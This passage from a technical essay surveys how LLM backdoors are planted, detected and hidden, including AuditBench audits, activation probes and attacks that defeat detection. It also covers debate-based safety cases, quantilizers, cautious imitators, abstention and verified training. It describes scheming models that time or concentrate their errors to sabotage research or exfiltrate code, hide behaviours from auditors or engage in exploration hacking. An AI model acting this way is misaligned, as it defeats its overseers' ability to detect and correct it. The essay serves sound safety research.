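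This method depends on the poisoned data appearing in text the model generates without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a different backdoor, one activated by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to this trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. At that rate, about 1,500 outputs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one related output. Generating them takes little compute, but an auditor who didn't already suspect Harry Potter would still have to recognize the clue. The researchers' score ranked the related output second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

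Ordinary training often produces a backdoor that also responds to inputs similar to its trigger, which makes the trigger easier to find. In *TokenScanner* (2026), which examines add-ons for image generators, most fragments of the trigger and many words close to it in the model's representation also set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words worked on language models too, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. By contrast, an almost correct signature does nothing in the signature backdoor of 2022. A scanner can try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token phrases, so to find a trigger that long it needs near misses to have some effect that can guide the search.

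An attacker can remove much of that help. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the models behaved normally on phrases that resembled the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a composite attack whose trigger combines one phrase in the system prompt with another in the user's message. Training on examples that contain only one of the phrases teaches the model to ignore either phrase alone.

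An auditor can also watch the model's activations for signs that it is about to misbehave. According to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*, linear probes on sleeper-agent models did this with an AUROC above 99%, even when the examples used to build the probe had nothing to do with the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the trigger was already known. It also found that features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behavior, so disabling those features may not disable the backdoor.

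A probe with an AUROC of 99% can still produce many false alarms. If its scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that caught 90% of triggered inputs would also flag about 2% of ordinary ones. A million ordinary inputs would then produce about 22,000 false alarms, and there might be only one triggered input to find.

### Auditing for behavior without a known trigger

The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers hidden behaviors in general. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behavior from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5,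 one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that read or alter activations did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and one meant to steer models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

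The best tool's performance depended heavily on how the behavior was trained into the model. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, even after the stronger training against confession. For models trained on conversations, its advantage over ordinary chat was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training.

These figures are probably too low for what a determined auditor could achieve now, with stronger models to do the questioning. In other respects, they overstate the auditor's ability. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, whereas a good trigger never does. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. An agent that submitted the same ten common suspicions every time would also sometimes be right.

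### Why the traces may not last

Backdoors planted through ordinary training have left traces in model after model. A plausible reason, besides careless attackers, is that gradient descent builds a trigger detector gradually from labeled examples, which favors simple features, strong signals and partial matches. Kaneko argues that a poisoner can't install a cryptographic verifier through labels alone, which also suggests that data poisoning is easier to catch than tampering by whoever trains the model.

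But most of these attackers tried only to preserve clean accuracy, a far weaker standard than the undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues defined. Detection fell when attackers targeted a particular defense, as with the hidden triggers of 2019 and the stronger training against confession in AuditBench. In 2026, researchers tried detectors on image classifiers with backdoors modeled on the theorems, and the detectors did little better than guessing.

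A fairer trial would mix clean and poisoned models, give the auditor no hints and let the attacker practice against the audit. Balcells Obeso and colleagues let the attacker practice, but against a screen for training data, and an auditor of the finished model could use other methods.

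## What can be assured beyond average accuracy, 2021 to 2026

Nobody knows how to make a capable model right on every input, so in some of the most careful safety arguments, researchers assume it will fail in a fraction ε of cases and try to show that those failures won't matter.

In 2021, Paul Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. In such a situation, developers don't have to foresee difficult inputs, because they can keep training the model on the inputs it receives in use. When those inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

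Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, put this into a formula. Let L be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the model makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system is at most of order Lk√T. If the signal leaves an error rate of ε, they suggest a bound of order

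Lk√T + LεT

The total loss from adapting to new inputs grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so it shrinks toward zero per decision, while the loss from the remaining errors grows in proportion to T. At ε = 1/10,000, with k = 1 and ignoring constants, the remaining errors cause the larger loss after 100 million decisions.

A model with that error rate gets about 100 out of a million decisions wrong. If the worst possible error is a misleading sentence in an internal memo, a company can tolerate 100 of them. But if one of the decisions is whether to copy the company's code to an outside server, L is enormous and the bound is useless. A model that can choose where it fails needs only one of its 100 failures for that decision. This is the placed-error case of the harm formula, with the model as the adversary.

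A low-stakes system can still cause harm, because damage can build up through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands well enough to correct.

### A safety case with an error rate in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data center. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data center. The main worry is sabotage, for example through faked results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

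1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game that rewards correct answers.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Continued training is meant to deal with a model that behaves well only while developers are training it. After deployment, every answer and action goes through the same debate and receives the same kind of reward as during training, so training never ends. This corrects only errors that the debate catches, and only after the model has made them.

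For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. They then estimate Z, the number of bad actions needed to sabotage the research. They expect that one false step would not be enough, because a checker debates the finished paper several times and staff use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

An average error rate gives limited protection because an agent can concentrate its errors in a few runs. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 1/10,000, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If errors are independent, a run has one error on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. An agent that can time its errors could make none in four runs and five in the next, which would sabotage 20% of its runs at the same average error rate. In general, if a run has n actions and sabotage takes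 Z bad ones, the average guarantees only that the share of sabotaged runs is at most nε/Z. The argument therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run.

Buhl and colleagues point out that bad actions could also accumulate across runs if the agent interferes with the resets, or if separate copies coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. They consider the whole argument weak with current techniques. The largest gap is that nobody can reliably rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

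*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases have mostly tried to justify a system that developers have already built. A hazard analysis would start from the possible harms and work back to the errors that could cause them, which an average error rate does not identify.

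### Debating claims that nobody can check in full

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. To keep the debate short, one system splits its claim into smaller ones, and the two pursue only one of these. A dishonest debater can exploit this to pass off a large composite number x as prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows that x is composite, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But finding a false one means factoring x, which may be infeasible, so the honest debater can't point to the flaw and doesn't win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen both in theory and in experiments with human debaters.

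In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the second debater's role. A prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the second debater, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim and earns a reward if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can reject the overall claim and still give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, it can expect the estimate to be off by only about one percentage point, so it gains almost nothing from the hidden flaw.

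In prover-estimator debate, the prover provably answers more than a 1 − 5ε share of questions correctly if it commits to a strategy, the estimator responds to that strategy, and both play nearly as well as they can. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. Developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked.

The proof has two main conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that its argument might lead to, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most s, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρs, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so is stable with ρ = 4. The original main theorem was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability. Three of the authors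 found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

If no stable argument exists for a claim, the protocol rejects it even when it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. It has to reject such claims because a correct argument that needs all of its 100 steps to hold may look just like one with a single hidden flaw.

The guarantee's conditions are harder to meet when arguments are long. Both must hold for all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of times the debaters split the claim. If an argument has 1,024 steps that must all be right, the debaters can halve it ten times, and ρ is 2 because an error in either half spoils the whole. For 99.99% correct answers, ε must be 1/50,000, so the conditions may fail on only about one question in 100 million. The proof lets the estimator use computation that grows with the square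 of that number, which is about 10¹⁶. Real debates might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove their result for questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. As with PAC learning, the theorem doesn't restrict which questions fall into the remaining 5ε.

### When one error is enough

The safety case does not hold in high-stakes settings, where by definition a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome. Continued training is not enough, because it corrects the model only after an error. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will ever be in low-stakes settings, though they hope that early systems could do useful safety research under careful conditions.

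This is why one of UK AISI's open problems is how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases. One idea on its agenda is to apply methods like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any out. The system would propose several actions, and a debate would weed out the bad ones. If each candidate independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad, two will both be bad only once in 100 million tries. But if a particular input triggers misbehavior, all the candidates may be bad, just as rerunning a deterministic model repeats its mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect this method to help keep the error rate at ε during deployment, but not to make high-stakes errors harmless.

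They also think human judges plausibly make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones, in which case the errors that survive training would be mostly inconsequential. That may well be true of accidental errors, but it is less reassuring for a scheming model, which would look for the severe errors that judges overlook.

### Random choice among good plans

Another approach is to limit how far an optimizer can depart from behavior that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

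Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution B over possible actions, such as what human experts would do. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top share q. It therefore takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the experts would. For any cost c that is never negative, whether or not the designers have thought of it,

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under B]

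If experts would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no strategy offers a better guaranteed result when hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the reason. If a strategy takes some action much more often than the experts do, the hidden harm could lie entirely in that action. If the experts never take that action, the possible harm is unlimited.

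Quantilization is a much tighter restriction than a limit on KL divergence because it limits every action separately, not just an average over actions. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the base distribution. An agent limited only to that divergence could take an action with a one-in-a-million base probability about 38% of the time, whereas the quantilizer takes it at most 0.01% of the time.

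The base distribution must contain a far smaller share of malicious actions than is acceptable in the quantilizer's output. Suppose a share ε of the base distribution is malicious and the malicious actions look the most useful. A quantilizer that samples from the top share q then picks a malicious action with probability ε/q, or every time if q is no larger than ε. Repeated use also multiplies the risk. An agent that makes six decisions in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times more likely than it is under the base distribution. The guarantee is therefore much stronger if the agent quantilizes once over whole plans.

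*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is unclear where a trusted base distribution would come from or how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

The guarantee can disappear if hidden effects may be very good as well as very bad. The experts might cause rare harms and equally rare benefits that balance out on average, but a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proved that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the experts has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* presents such unlimited effects as the appropriate assumption for a fully general autonomous task.

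Carey tested quantilizers on three games with a flawed reward. In Video Pinball, for instance, a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the flawed reward in all three games, as measured by the designer's real objective. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated robot hops forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The results are good evidence against maximizing a flawed reward but weak evidence that quantilization is better than imitation.

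### Asking for help

An imitator can also avoid acting on its own when it is uncertain what the person it imitates would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the cautious imitator that a 2024 paper proposed as a safer base for reinforcement learning. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of a human demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. It starts with a list of possible models and updates their weights as it observes the demonstrator's actions. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones, where α is a small number such as 10⁻¹⁴.

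In a worked example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator considers about half a million models of the demonstrator. At one point, plausible models give a particular recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator uses the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

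As long as the true model of the demonstrator stays on the shortlist, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The chance that the true model ever drops off the list is at most α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. This guarantee is much stronger than a bound on the average error rate. It doesn't assume that inputs keep coming from one distribution or that the world resets after a mistake, so it also covers situations an attacker sets up.

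However, the true model must be on the original list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, because any computational model will differ somewhat from a real person. Their bound on how often the imitator asks for help is also very loose. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to a number proportional to 1/α³, which is 10⁴² in the restaurant example. The imitator will eventually ask rarely, but the theorem does not usefully estimate when.

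The theorem is similarly weak for harms that the demonstrator would cause very rarely rather than never. At the restaurant example's settings, it gives a meaningful limit only for events whose original probability is below e^(−10¹⁷), so it is useful mainly for actions that the demonstrator would never take.

### Declining to answer

If no demonstrator is available, a system can abstain. Suppose the training data are clean and the target belongs to a known class of functions. A learner that answers only when all functions in that class that fit the data agree will never give a wrong answer, even on an input an attacker chose.

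Avoiding all errors can require the cautious learner to abstain on almost every input. This happens with the earlier example of functions that output 1 on a single secret input and 0 everywhere else. After any number of examples labeled 0, each unseen input could still be the secret one, so the learner abstains on all of them, even though always answering 0 would be right nearly every time.

Using a model's own confidence score to decide when to abstain offers no protection against a dishonest trainer, because a backdoored model can be perfectly confident on a triggered input. An attacker may also be satisfied if the system refuses to answer at a critical moment. UK AISI notes that abstaining also keeps the model's answers to difficult inputs out of further training. It leaves open whether a system can decline unsafe questions and still keep the user's total loss within a provable limit.

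### Checking how the model was made

A client who wants assurance about a purchased model can ask the trainer for proof. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied this in 2021 in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. Measuring a model's error rate is easy, but it is harder to know whether a better model was possible when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. In their protocols, the client exchanges messages with a trainer it doesn't trust. If the client accepts, then with high probability

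err(g) ≤ (lowest error rate in the class) + ε

For some classes, the client needs far less data than it would take to learn the model, while for others it needs nearly as much. Either way, the certificate covers only the error rate. Snoogle's signature backdoor raises that rate negligibly, so the bank would accept the backdoored model as readily as the original.

In verified training, the trainer provides a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed program on agreed data, which stops it from adding a signature verifier to the finished network. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since a trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering with them alone.

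The client and trainer can generate the random numbers together. The trainer picks a random string and sends the client a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the trainer from changing it later. The client then sends a random string, and the trainer reveals its own. They combine the strings by flipping each bit of one wherever the other has a 1. The result is random if either party is honest, because neither can choose its string after seeing the other's. If the trainer refuses to reveal its string, the client has to reject the model, since otherwise the trainer could keep restarting until it liked the result.

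Proving a large computation generally takes far more work than running it, and training a modern language model is already one of the largest computations that companies run. A proof of training also can't show that the agreed data were clean. The proof would still be valid if someone had slipped 250 poisoned documents into the data, or if training on clean data had produced a deceptive model. Since an update can activate hidden misbehavior, the client needs a new proof, or new tests, after every change to the weights.

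### Checking each answer

Sometimes a user can ignore how a model was made and check its output instead. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a simple verification program that the answer is correct, so the user has to trust only that program.

Suppose a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. It answers 18 and supplies the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both inputs and that

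4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. If a backdoored model answered 9, no pair of whole numbers would pass the check, because every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

Average accuracy still has a role, but a smaller one. A self-proving model is useful only if it produces a correct answer and a convincing proof on most inputs from D, while the verifier protects the user on every input. For some tasks, the verifier has a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, but the user can usually make that chance negligible by repeating the check. The verifier rejects the model's errors as they occur, wherever an adversary places them, so the error budget becomes a limit on how often the user goes without an answer.

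An adversary could still use a backdoor to make the model fail to supply a proof on chosen inputs, which might be serious in an emergency. If several answers are correct, the model could also output the one that suits the adversary. For example, two programs may both meet a specification while one leaks data in a way the specification doesn't forbid.

The greater limitation is that many tasks have no precise standard of correctness for a verifier to check. A program can confirm that one number divides another, but it can't confirm a diagnosis or a decision to grant a loan. Debate is meant to extend the method to such questions by having a human judge the argument at the end, so its guarantee is again an average over questions.

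### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk uses include medical devices, hiring and assessing creditworthiness, so Snoogle's loan model would probably be covered. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate.

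The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027 for those in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Measured accuracy is evidence of how accurate a model is on inputs like those in the test, but it is much weaker evidence of robustness. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) reports that many classifiers withstand random changes to an image but fail when someone calculates the change from the model's gradients. In an image with many pixels, a random change almost never points in the harmful direction, so random stress tests would miss the problem.

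The survey illustrates the effect of high dimension with points on a sphere of radius 1, where the correct label depends on the hemisphere. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of random points lie within 0.1 of the plane through the equator, so a small change can flip the answer of even a perfect classifier. But a point that crosses the equator belongs to the other class, so the example doesn't by itself explain why classifiers also fail on images that look unchanged to people. The survey also covers other theorems about such failures, under various assumptions about the data and the network.

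The Act's cybersecurity duty requires systems to resist unauthorized third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. An accuracy test can reveal little about any of these. Bastounis and colleagues describe stealth attacks, in which someone alters a few weights so that the model gives a chosen answer on one target input and performs as before on a large validation set.

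These attacks are possible because points in high dimensions are easy to separate. For three million random points in a 50-dimensional ball, there is a more than 99% chance that every point is a corner of the smallest convex shape enclosing them all. A single neuron can then respond to any one of the points and to none of the others. Large networks usually have redundant neurons, so an attacker can replace one without any visible effect. Developers can use the same technique to correct a single known error.

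The wording about third parties clearly covers an outsider who poisons data and loan applicants who alter their applications. It also covers Snoogle if the bank is the legal provider and Snoogle only supplies a component, so the bank has to guard against Snoogle. But if Snoogle sells the complete system under its own name, the duty to keep attackers out falls on Snoogle, which planted the backdoor. A model that becomes deceptive during honest training is not a third party, though the general duties of accuracy and robustness would still apply.

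Bastounis and colleagues argue that general, unquantified rules on reliability must account for theorems showing that some vulnerabilities are inevitable. A regulator also can't reasonably expect a provider to prove by testing that a model has no backdoors, since for some models no efficient test exists. It could instead require evidence about how the provider obtained the data, the weights and the random numbers.

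### NIST's taxonomy

NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, with a new edition in 2025. It is voluntary guidance that defines types of attack and describes possible defenses, and it doesn't set an error budget. Its categories are useful here because an accuracy figure is informative about some attacks and nearly worthless against others:

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | What an ordinary accuracy test can show |
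|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Corrupts training data to make the model worse in general | The loss of accuracy, if the tester knows what to expect |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training data to change the answers on a few chosen inputs | Almost nothing, unless the test includes those inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Corrupts training data so that a trigger changes the answer | Almost nothing, unless the test includes the trigger |
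| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model itself | Only side effects on ordinary inputs |
| Evasion | Alters an input when the model is in use | Nothing, unless the test includes altered inputs |

A tester can add altered inputs to the test, but the result applies only to the methods used to alter them. A model that resists every published attack may still respond to a signature that only its trainer can produce.
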